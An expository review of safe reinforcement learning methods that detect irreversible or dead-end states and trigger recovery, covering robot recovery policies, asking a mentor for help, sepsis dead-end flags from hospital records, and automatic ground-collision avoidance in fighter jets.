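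In the maze, the classifier labelled every region away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left, but these false alarms were harmless. Missed alarms do more harm, because a robot that wrongly believes it can go back may stay stuck for a long time without calling for help. Xie and colleagues expect this where irreversible states turn up only late in training. They also prove that if the reversibility estimate is wrong by at most δ everywhere, the policy loses at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)² in value. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a negligible ε, an error of 1 percent gives a bound of 200. Since the total value can't exceed 100, the bound is informative only when the error is below half a percent.

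### Whose mistakes count as risk

Returning all the way to the start is often more than safety requires. A robot that is about to tip over a carton of milk only has to steady the carton. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, therefore estimate the risk of a constraint violation and train a recovery policy to reduce it. The risk satisfies

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

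where c is 1 if the constraint is violated and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A violation that is certain to come k steps later gives a risk of γ^k. If the risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a limit, the recovery policy acts instead.

The first estimate comes from recordings in which the researchers deliberately caused violations, for instance by steering towards the nearest obstacle. For a simulated arm that has to pull one block out of a group, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 worked nearly as well. When a recovery action replaces the one the task policy proposed, the method records the outcome as if the proposed action had led to it. Without this step, the task policy can't learn what its proposals lead to, and it rarely completed the task when tested that way.

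Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations. In six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In three training runs on a real surgical research robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, it was three times as high. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so usually either the alarm had come too late for that policy or the policy was not good enough.

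The main criticism of Recovery RL is that it intervenes too early. Suppose the driver of the car travelling at 20 m/s is a learner who brakes late and crashes half the time once the car is within 40 m of the wall. The learner's risk at 40 m is 0.5, so a filter with a limit of 0.3 takes over there, treating the state as a dead end even though a good driver could still stop. The filter also prevents the learner from practising between 40 m and 25 m, so there are no new data to correct the risk estimate.

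Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, illustrate this argument with a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. They describe the estimate in Recovery RL as the task policy's risk. That isn't quite right, because Thananjeyan and colleagues train it on the combined policy, in which the recovery policy has already replaced the riskiest actions. The estimate therefore accounts for later rescues, but it still includes every mistake the filter lets through, so a weaker form of the criticism holds.

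The corrected method, DEA-RRL, measures the risk under the recovery policy alone. Suppose nothing is random and every doomed state leads to failure within H steps. Under the best recovery policy, the risk is then 0 in every recoverable state and at least γ^(H−1) in every doomed one. With γ = 0.9 and H = 15, the threshold can be set anywhere between 0 and 0.23. With a learned recovery policy, the estimate marks the boundary of the states that policy can recover from, which is the boundary a filter needs.

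The table shows results for three simulated robots that have to reach goals without entering forbidden areas.

| Robot and method | Average reward | Test runs with a violation | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, no filter | 12.6 | 75.3% | 12,375 |
| Point robot, Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 408 |
| Point robot, DEA-RRL | 14.1 | 3.5% | 236 |
| Car, no filter | 16.7 | 73.0% | 14,850 |
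| Car, Recovery RL | 1.8 | 4.3% | 1,006 |
| Car, DEA-RRL | 15.4 | 9.1% | 786 |
| Four-legged robot, no filter | 17.0 | 90.8% | 31,450 |
| Four-legged robot, Recovery RL | 7.0 | 22.0% | 546 |
| Four-legged robot, DEA-RRL | 7.0 | 4.8% | 706 |

For the point robot and the car, DEA-RRL recovers nearly all the reward that Recovery RL loses. When Zhang and colleagues attached both filters to the same finished policy for the point robot, the Recovery RL filter overrode 55 percent of its steps and the DEA-RRL filter 28 percent. But intervening only at the recovery policy's boundary leaves less room for error, and the car broke its constraint twice as often with DEA-RRL as with Recovery RL. For both methods, the count of violations during training excludes those in the two million recorded steps they learned from beforehand.

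### Unfamiliar states and unreliable rescues

A risk estimate can be low merely because the network has no data on states like the present one. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, add a second check for this case. Their network gives four numbers for each state and action. One is m, from which the method computes the risk. The other three, ν, α and β, describe how well the data support m, and the uncertainty is

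β / (ν(α − 1))

which falls as the evidence ν grows. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its limit. One pass through the network takes 2.6 milliseconds on the real robot, against 8.2 for a group of separately trained networks.

Shithil and Liu tested the method on two simulated tasks and one real task, in which a robot arm learns to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching the rest of the circuit board. They trained the arm with each method in three separate three-hour sessions.

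| Filter | Successful insertions after training | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 56 |
| Risk, ordinary network | 68% | 35 |
| Risk only, SEVI's network | 66% | 32 |
| Risk and uncertainty, SEVI's network | 83% | 15 |

The improvement comes from the uncertainty check, since SEVI's network does no better than an ordinary one when the filter uses only the network's risk estimate. Adding the check reduced unsafe events in the simulated tasks by 34 and 14 percent. Even in familiar conditions, the network detected only 82 percent of the unsafe USB runs and raised false alarms in 14 percent of the safe ones. Detection fell to 57 percent when unfamiliar objects were in view and the cable was in a different position.

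SEVI's recovery policy learned from 200 rescues that people steered by remote control. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), which simulates walking robots with a ready-made recovery controller, shows more clearly how much depends on the quality of such a policy. Its boundary is a limit, chosen by the designer rather than learned, on how far the robot's height and tilt may differ from an upright stance. The controller takes over beyond that limit, which widens during training.

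Common learning algorithms would adjust the walking policy as if it had chosen every recorded action, including those the recovery controller took during these rescues. SafeExplorer leaves the controller's actions out of this adjustment but still counts their consequences in the total reward. It also trains the walking policy to imitate the controller, but only in successful rescues.

| Simulated robot | Falls in training, no recovery | Falls in training, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if falls in training the recovery controller count |
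|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1, a model of a commercial robot dog | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column gives the fair comparison for a robot that starts from scratch. For Ant, it implies roughly 18,000 falls before the main training began, though the controller can be reused in later training runs.

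Ant's controller was also the least reliable, with 8.7 percent of its rescues ending in a fall. With the same controller, a robot trained using an adaptation of Recovery RL fell about 52,000 times, more often than a robot with no recovery. SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions that didn't restrict imitation to successful rescues reached it in at most two. On another simulated walker, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as having none. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a controller before any training relies on it, to measure how often it catches the robot.

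### Asking before acting

All these methods learn from failures, whether their own or recorded ones. If the first failure would be irreparable, the agent needs another source of knowledge. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor. At each step t the agent receives an input x_t, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action y_t or asks. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action for x_t and takes it. The function μ_t(x, y) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it. The agent's *regret* over T steps is the mentor's chance of surviving them all minus its own:

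R = Π μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

where m(x) is the mentor's action. The aim is for the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks in a smaller and smaller share of the steps.

To learn anything about inputs on which it hasn't asked, the agent must be able to transfer advice between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action for x′ is nearly as safe in x as the mentor's action for x itself:

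|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

How well this holds depends on the mentor's style. Suppose the mentor drives the car at 20 m/s, and passing the 25 m mark without braking counts as the catastrophe. A mentor who starts braking at 40 m is easy to copy, because the advice to keep driving comes only from distances above 40 m, and following it does no harm until the car reaches 25 m. If the mentor brakes only at 25 m, following the advice from 25.1 m for another 10 cm leads to the catastrophe.

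Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions on inputs drawn evenly from the range between 0 and 1, which is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by a coin toss, is perfectly safe. The other causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times, it learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It then chooses wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks for help on a share of its decisions that falls to zero, there are cases like this in which the regret approaches 1.

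The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of sufficiently simple policies. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions to those situations. Rules of the form "brake when the wall is nearer than some distance" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes at the larger of two distances and keeps driving at the smaller. If the dimension is finite and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily on a few values, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approach zero. The same holds for arbitrary inputs if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition.

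The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. At random moments, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. Before taking an action, it also asks the mentor if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

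The share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor a question can fall slowly. For inputs with n dimensions, it falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent would ask on 10 percent of a million steps for n = 1 but 72 percent for n = 10. The mentor must always be available and follow a fixed policy. It need not be perfect, but the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

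The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't capture how one action can make every later situation worse. Plaut and colleagues left that case open. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) solves it under similar assumptions. In environments with irreversible actions and no resets, its algorithm keeps both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor growing more slowly than T. An agent that got trapped halfway through would lose reward in proportion to T, so the chance of such a trap has to approach zero as T grows.

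### Help before the boundary and help after it

PAINT's robot calls a person about once every 25,000 steps, after a failure that the person can repair. If it drops a mug, the mug stays on the floor, so nothing gets worse if the person takes an hour to arrive. Plaut and colleagues' agent never needs to experience the failure, but it has to ask before it acts in any unfamiliar situation, and most of those situations may turn out to be harmless. PAINT's approach saves a great deal of human time when the failure is a dropped mug, but its request comes too late if the mug breaks or the robot injures someone.

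The agent also has to ask for help early enough to get an answer before it reaches the boundary. If a person needs two seconds to look at the scene and decide, the car at 20 m/s has to ask at least 65 m from the wall. The theory leaves out this delay because, in the theory, the agent's situation doesn't change while the mentor thinks. This simplification is reasonable for an arm that can stop above a table, but not for a robot that is already losing its balance.

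Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a person when the recovery policy takes over, if a good recovery policy is hard to learn. The call comes before the failure, but possibly after the last point at which the robot could have recovered on its own. The person can still prevent the failure if they can do something the robot can't, such as catching a mug that is already sliding off the table.

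## Finding dead ends in the records of sepsis patients

A robot can practise getting back to safety, but doctors can't experiment on intensive-care patients to learn which treatments make death unavoidable, so the evidence has to come from records of past care. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) searched such records for dead ends in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They define a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. Hospital records show when a patient died, but not when the patient entered a dead end.

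Their method, Dead-end Discovery, looks for treatments to avoid. Finding the best treatment would require knowing how every alternative would turn out, and the records contain too few of the alternatives. Advising against a treatment requires knowing only that it usually ends badly. Killian told MIT News that this approach needs less data.

### Two values for every treatment

The method assigns a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. It uses no discount, so a death counts the same however far ahead it lies. Q_D(s, a) is the average total reward if the patient in state s receives treatment a and then the best possible care. Since the total is −1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who recovers, −Q_D is the minimum probability of death after that treatment. Fatemi and colleagues divide this probability into three parts:

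−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads into a dead end, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies in the next step. M_D is the probability that the patient is still recoverable after that step but dies later despite the best care. Q_D is the negative of the sum of these three probabilities, so if they are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, Q_D is −0.8.

In a true dead end, every possible course ends in death and collects −1 exactly once, so the average, Q_D, is −1 for every treatment. Conversely, a state is a dead end if even its best treatment has the value −1. That treatment can't leave any chance of recovery or of reaching a state with a higher value, because either would raise the average. The patient's next state is therefore death or another state with the value −1, where the same argument applies.

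A second value, Q_R, uses a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so it is the maximum probability of recovery. If every stay ends in either recovery or death, exact values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and Q_R adds no information. But learned values contain errors, so the method trains a separate network for each and raises a flag only if both values cross their thresholds.

The values also limit how often a policy may choose a treatment. Fatemi and colleagues call a policy secure if it meets the following condition: when a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability λ or more, the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. Nobody knows these probabilities, but the rule

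π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

guarantees the condition, because −Q_D is never smaller than P_D + F_D. In the example, Q_D = −0.8 limits the treatment to 20 percent. The condition alone would allow 40 percent, but the rule also counts the later deaths in M_D.

Inside a dead end, the rule limits the probability of every treatment to zero. No policy can obey it, because the probabilities of the treatments must add up to 1. The rule can keep a patient away from a dead end, but it can't be used to choose treatments for a patient who is already in one.

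### Flags in 19,611 records

The records came from a Boston hospital and covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 44 variables, such as heart rate and blood test results. The 25 treatment choices combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

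A single set of measurements leaves out much of a patient's condition, so the researchers trained one network to condense the patient's history into 64 numbers and predict the next measurements from them. Two other networks learned Q_D and Q_R from these numbers. Because fewer than one patient in ten died, every batch of 64 training examples included two extra final steps from patients who had died. The researchers kept a fifth of the patients for testing (2,660 who survived and 282 who died).

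A patient's state gets a red flag if the median of Q_D over the 25 treatments is at most −0.25 and the median of Q_R is at most 0.75. A looser yellow flag uses −0.15 and 0.85. The treatment the patient received can also get a flag, based on its own Q_D and Q_R. The table shows the red flags in the test group.

| Time before the last record | Non-survivors in a flagged state | Survivors in a flagged state | Non-survivors given a flagged treatment | Survivors given a flagged treatment |
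|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 hours | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 8 hours | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude from the second row that 2.7 percent of non-survivors had entered an unavoidable path to death up to 48 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. That 2.7 percent is at most seven people, because it includes only patients whose records go back that far, and the percentages given for that time are consistent with five patients out of 185.

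Long-lasting red flags distinguish non-survivors from survivors better than brief ones. Among non-survivors, 13.9 percent had a red flag throughout their last eight hours and 5 percent throughout their last 24. Only 0.5 percent of survivors ever had a red flag for more than eight hours. In their first eight hours, 89.3 percent of non-survivors had no flag, which Fatemi and colleagues take as a sign that these patients may still have been savable when they arrived. But the method misses many patients close to death. Four hours before their last record, 78 percent of non-survivors had no red flag, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a patient could still recover.

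### Earlier flags from the worst outcomes

Dead-end Discovery rates a treatment by its average outcome. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) instead estimates the whole distribution of outcomes and rates the treatment by its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. To compute it, the program draws 1,000 values from the learned distribution, sorts them and averages the lowest 1,000 × α.

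Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 values are −1, for death, and the other 950 are 0. The plain average is −0.05, so the original method does not flag the treatment. With α = 0.1, the worst 100 values include all 50 deaths, so the CVaR is −0.5. Killian and colleagues use −0.5 as their threshold, so the new version flags the treatment even though 95 percent of patients survive.

If death and recovery are the only outcomes and p is the probability of death, then

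CVaR_α = −min(1, p/α)

With a threshold of −0.5, a flag goes up as soon as p reaches α/2, which is 5 percent for α = 0.1 and 2.5 percent for α = 0.05. A smaller α therefore works much like a stricter threshold on the ordinary risk of death. A patient who is getting worse crosses it sooner, and so do many patients who are only moderately ill. (The learned distributions also contain values between −1 and 0, so the formula describes the real networks only approximately.)

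The new version also adds a penalty during training that lowers the values of treatments rarely seen in the records. This prevents the network from overestimating those treatments, but it can also make them look dangerous. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026), which uses a simulated sepsis task, points out that a rarely given treatment is not necessarily unsafe. Killian and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.035. In their tests, weights above 0.2 made the new version worse than the original at every α.

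They trained both versions on the records of 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, using hourly steps. The next table gives results for the test group of 167 non-survivors and 1,070 survivors. A patient counts as flagged if any flag was raised during the stay. The last column is calculated from the other two and the size of each group.

| Method | Non-survivors never flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who survived |
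|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold −0.15 | 59% | 11% | 63% |
| New version, α = 1 | 42% | 16% | 64% |
| New version, α = 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 74% |
| New version, α = 0.1 | 9% | 70% | 83% |
| New version, α = 0.05 | 5% | 80% | 84% |

At α = 0.05, the new version misses very few of the patients who died, but it flags four out of five survivors. The original method flags 11 percent of survivors, far above the 0.2 percent in the first study. The gap reflects different data, a looser threshold and a different way of counting. The first study counted flags at one moment, whereas this one can flag a patient at any of dozens of moments.

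The area under the curve is the fairest summary because it covers all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen non-survivor as in more danger than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. The original method scored 0.66 and the new version 0.79. Adding only the penalty to the original, or only learning the distribution, gave 0.77, so either change alone produced most of the improvement.

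Killian and colleagues also report that the new version warned about 10 hours earlier on average. They compared the two versions at fixed thresholds, where the new one also raised more flags among survivors. Some of the extra time may therefore come from flagging patients more readily. Comparing the versions at equal false-alarm rates would separate this effect from any improvement in detection.

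### Whether the flagged patients could have lived

A value of −0.25 is far from −1 and, taken literally, allows a 75 percent chance of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues argue that networks of this kind tend to overestimate values, so the estimates for patients in real danger are too close to zero. They chose the thresholds that best separated survivors from non-survivors. But thresholds chosen this way can only identify a group with high mortality, which may include many patients whom other care would have saved.

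Some flagged patients survived. No one survives a true dead end, so these patients were in a recoverable state when they were flagged. If the percentages at 48 hours applied to the whole test group, the flagged patients would be seven or eight non-survivors and five survivors. Survivors make up this much of the flagged group despite the low false positive rate because they outnumber non-survivors by more than nine to one overall.

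Using the median weakens the conclusion further. A state is a dead end only if even the best treatment fails, but the median can cross the threshold while 12 of the 25 treatments remain above it. Fatemi and colleagues had a good reason to avoid the maximum. The network makes its most extreme errors on treatments with few examples, and the maximum would select any such treatment that the network wrongly rated as safe. The median protects against these errors, but it measures whether a middling choice of treatment is dangerous rather than whether the best one is.

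The error rates may also be too low. Fatemi and colleagues set their thresholds after looking at histograms of the values, and the published histograms come from the test patients. Testing the thresholds on new patients would be stricter.

Another problem is that a non-survivor's final state is the last entry in the record, though the patient may have died up to 48 hours later. The researchers state that the deaths also include cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop.

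They also examined the notes on three patients who died. All three sets of notes mention a possible or planned move to comfort care, in which doctors stop trying to prolong life and treat only pain and distress. One patient's family requested this eight hours after the last quoted report, and the patient died shortly afterwards. Fatemi and colleagues read the first patient's notes as confirmation that dead ends exist. The notes do show that staff and relatives had lost hope, but when life-prolonging treatment stops because people expect a death, the death can't show that they were right. If doctors always withdrew that treatment in a certain condition, every patient with the condition would die, and the networks would learn a value near −1 even if some of those patients could have recovered.

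### When sicker patients get stronger treatment

Doctors choose treatments for reasons that the records may not contain, a problem called *confounding*. Suppose two groups of patients look identical in the data, but doctors can see at the bedside that one group is sicker. Half of the sicker patients and a tenth of the others die, whatever dose they receive. If doctors give the high dose to the sicker patients and the low dose to the rest, the records show 50 percent mortality with the high dose and 10 percent with the low one.

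A network trained on these records sets Q_D to −0.5 for the high dose and −0.1 for the low dose. The security rule then restricts the high dose, even though it did no harm. Sicker patients also seem to have a 90 percent chance of survival on the low dose, when their real chance is 50 percent. Confounding can therefore cause both false alarms and missed ones.

In a related study, *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that non-survivors of septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, had received higher doses of fluids and vasopressors than survivors. They attribute this to the non-survivors' more complex conditions.

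Fatemi and colleagues tried to address the concern by aligning patients' records at their first flag, red or yellow. They selected 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after it. The two groups had similar values and organ-failure scores before the flag and diverged only afterwards. They argue that the groups were therefore not inherently different. They also found that estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doses rose sharply, and that the treatments given had lower values than the fifth-best option. They suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline.

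The same pattern would appear if patients got worse for other reasons and doctors responded with higher doses. Selection also explains part of the similarity before the flag, because every patient in the comparison crossed the same threshold at that moment. The similarity covers only what the hospital measured, so doctors may have noticed a difference that they did not record.

More measurements don't necessarily remove confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) uses a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, with 421 features for each, to describe how confounding can make learned treatment policies look better than they are. Killian and colleagues say they make no causal claims about treatments. Fatemi and colleagues leave the entanglement of treatments and outcomes for further work.

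Even complete records would not show what would have happened under a different treatment. A flagged patient who died may have been in a dead end, or may never have received a treatment that would have worked. *medR* (2026), a paper on choosing rewards for clinical learning, notes that a very sick patient may die despite optimal care and a robust one may survive poor care. The published false positive rates count only flagged patients who survived as false positives, so they leave out every flagged patient who died but could have lived.

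### Hours before death

The 48 hours in the first study and the 10 extra hours in the second are lead times before failure. A patient who was already in a dead end when flagged could not have been saved in that time. The 77 survivors in the first-flag comparison were still recoverable when flagged, so their alarms came before the point of no return, if they were approaching one.

Researchers can measure the lead time before the boundary in a small artificial world, though not in hospital records. Both research groups used LifeGate, a grid in which an agent has to reach a safe exit. One region is designed to be a dead end. Whatever the agent does there, at each step it drifts towards a deadly edge with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is, so it dies after a random number of steps.

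Killian and colleagues ran two deliberately poor policies 10,000 times in total and recorded when each method raised its first alarm relative to the edge of the dead-end region. The new version raised its alarm three steps earlier on average. In the examples they show, it warned before the agent entered the region, while the original gave no adequate warning until the agent was inside. The two methods again used different thresholds, which by the formula above correspond to a 5 percent risk of death for the new version and 15 percent for the original.

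In a hospital, the length of a time step also limits how precisely a method could locate a boundary. Fatemi and colleagues cite evidence that several treatments reduce deaths when given within 10 to 180 minutes of suspected sepsis. A patient could therefore pass from recoverable to doomed within a single four-hour step, and averaging the step's measurements would hide the order of events.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Treatment policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and most consistently overall, provided that training used a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour. The study tested recommended treatments, so its results don't show how much dead-end flags would improve with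 shorter steps.

Shorter steps still impose a regular timetable on decisions that doctors make at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that models trained on fixed steps adapt poorly when the timing becomes unpredictable. The usual tests on old records can't reveal this weakness if researchers divided those records into fixed steps too.

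### Other hospitals and the use of flags

Yang and colleagues applied Dead-end Discovery to 7,792 patients with septic shock, a quarter of whom died. With thresholds of −0.16 and 0.84, the method flagged 8.3 percent of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, and 0.7 percent of those given to survivors. Four hours before death, the figures were 29.7 and 2.1 percent. These results resemble the original ones, but the researchers tuned the thresholds on the test patients.

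Their records and those of Killian and colleagues also came from the same Boston hospital, so the networks may have learned that hospital's habits, including when its doctors increase doses or withdraw care. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its advice. No one appears to have published a validation of dead-end flags at a different hospital since, though suitable data exist. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the Boston records to develop a method for choosing steroid doses, then tested it on a separate database called eICU.

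Testing the flags on a second hospital's records would show whether they still predict death under different doctors. It would not show that those deaths were unavoidable, because those records would also contain only the treatments that patients received. To find out whether acting on a flag saves lives, a hospital would have to compare patients whose doctors see the flags with similar patients whose doctors do not, ideally assigning patients to the two groups at random.

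Fatemi and colleagues intend the flags to draw doctors' attention to a patient early and to narrow the choice of treatments. They warn against reading even a red flag as an exact mathematical dead end, which is more cautious than their statement that 2.7 percent of non-survivors had entered unavoidable paths to death. Like Killian and colleagues, they say that hospitals should never deny anyone treatment because of the flags alone. Doing so could also make the method look more accurate than it is, because flagged patients who might have recovered would die without care, and a network retrained on their records would learn to flag similar patients with more confidence.

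## Last-moment intervention in aircraft and cars

Doctors can ignore a false dead-end flag because it only advises them. Some safety systems in aircraft and cars take over the controls, so a false alarm overrides a person who may be doing nothing wrong. Designers therefore try to make these systems intervene at the last moment when they can still prevent a crash.

### Why the system waits

In *controlled flight into terrain*, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the leading cause of death in F-16 fighter jets. Some of these pilots are unconscious because the g-forces of a hard turn have drained the blood from their heads. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation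 at 28 seconds. A warning can't help during that time, so US engineers developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which flies the recovery itself.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. A system that took over on every low pass would disrupt their work and lose their trust. Altunkaya and Özkol call an unnecessary or badly timed takeover a *nuisance*. A takeover can also be a nuisance because it is too gentle. Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and a constant 200 m/s, losing 100 m of height per second. A 5 g pull-up with the wings level stops the descent after about 134 m, and a 3 g pull-up after about 264 m. The gentler recovery therefore has to begin 1.3 s earlier, when a pilot planning a 5 g pull-up would not yet need to act.

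Researchers therefore ask for a recovery that is "timely and aggressive". Timely means that

min over t of [ h_aircraft(t) − h_terrain(t) ] = h_buffer

so the aircraft clears the ground by exactly a chosen safety distance at the closest point. Aggressive means that at least one command, such as the pitch rate, stays at its limit until then. The system must also "do no harm". The manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to intervene. These limits determine how hard the jet can pull, and so how late the recovery can start. A recovery timed this way leaves no margin except the buffer, which has to cover every error in the terrain map, the measured position and the predicted flight path.

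### From prediction to takeover

Throughout the flight, Auto-GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery began at that moment, first rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up. It compares this path with a digital map of terrain heights and finds the smallest clearance. If the clearance is larger than the buffer, the system does nothing. When the clearance has shrunk to the buffer, the system takes over. A banked jet reaches that point sooner, because in the dive above it loses another 50 m of height for every half second of rolling.

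This calculation finds the boundary of the states from which one recovery policy works, which may lie well inside the viability kernel. It leaves out other escapes, such as a turn along a valley, so in some terrain the system takes over earlier than a skilled pilot would have to act. But the system has to predict only one path, and if the prediction is right, that path proves the jet can still recover.

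The system entered service on the F-16 in November 2014. Altunkaya and Özkol cite statistics showing that it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019, and a projection that it would save nine pilots, 11 aircraft and $400 million over the F-16's remaining service life. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have pulled up in time, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if the pilot was distracted. The figures also leave out needless takeovers, on which pilots' opinions give some indirect evidence. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) summarises field research in which most pilots trusted the system, though another study raised the possibility that novices become complacent.

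Altunkaya and Özkol propose a method that doesn't predict the whole path. They use a *control barrier function*, a quantity b that must stay at or above zero, here the height above the buffer. For a quantity whose second derivative the controls can change, the method requires at every moment that

b″ + k₁b′ + k₀b ≥ 0

The constants k₁ and k₀ determine when the system steps in. A jet descending steadily at 100 m/s has to start levelling out 200 m above the buffer with k₁ = 2 and k₀ = 1, or 400 m above it with k₁ = 1 and k₀ = 0.25. No single choice of constants gives a last-second recovery in every dive, so the method adjusts the response according to pitch angle, bank angle and airspeed. A second set of barrier functions keeps the commands within the aircraft's limits. The method prevented a crash in 849 of 850 randomly chosen simulated dives.

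### Learning the recovery manoeuvre

Sevgili and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace replaced the fixed manoeuvre with one that an agent learned by reinforcement learning. The agent controls the ailerons and elevator of a simulated jet trainer. Its inputs include the aircraft's motion, three distances to the ground below, and a 16-by-16 grid of distances to the terrain ahead, which a program computes from a digital map. A small image network condenses the grid, because 256 separate inputs would make learning much harder. When it was given only a single distance straight ahead, the agent had too narrow a view to find an escape route.

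The agent can earn up to 250 points for a perfect performance, and it loses 250 for a collision or for exceeding the limit on negative g-forces. While the terrain ahead is within ten seconds' flight, the reward prioritizes avoiding it. Once the way is clear, the agent also earns points for flying level.

The paper shows graphs of one rescue and reports that company experts were satisfied, but it gives no success rate, so readers can't compare the learned manoeuvre with the fixed one. It also doesn't test whether the agent would be a nuisance to pilots by taking over too early. The training runs began 750 to 2,000 m from the terrain, about 4 to 10 s away at 200 m/s. In the dive above, over flat ground, a 5 g pull-up can begin as late as 1.3 s before impact. The agent has therefore learned how to escape, but a separate calculation would still have to determine when it should take over.

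### Flying along the limit

Singletary and colleagues tested a different kind of safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024 and reported the results in 2026. The filter, called Guardrails, kept the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and position while a pilot on board deliberately tried to break them.

Guardrails also relies on one recovery manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. From the jet's current state, it simulates this turn with simplified equations of motion and calculates a margin h, the smaller of two numbers. One is the smallest distance to any limit during the turn, and the other shows whether the turn ends in a safe state. It then mixes two commands:

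command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h))

When the margin h is large, the recovery command's weight λ is close to zero and the pilot flies as usual. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the recovery command takes over completely. With β = 1, λ is 5 percent at h = 3 and 37 percent at h = 1.

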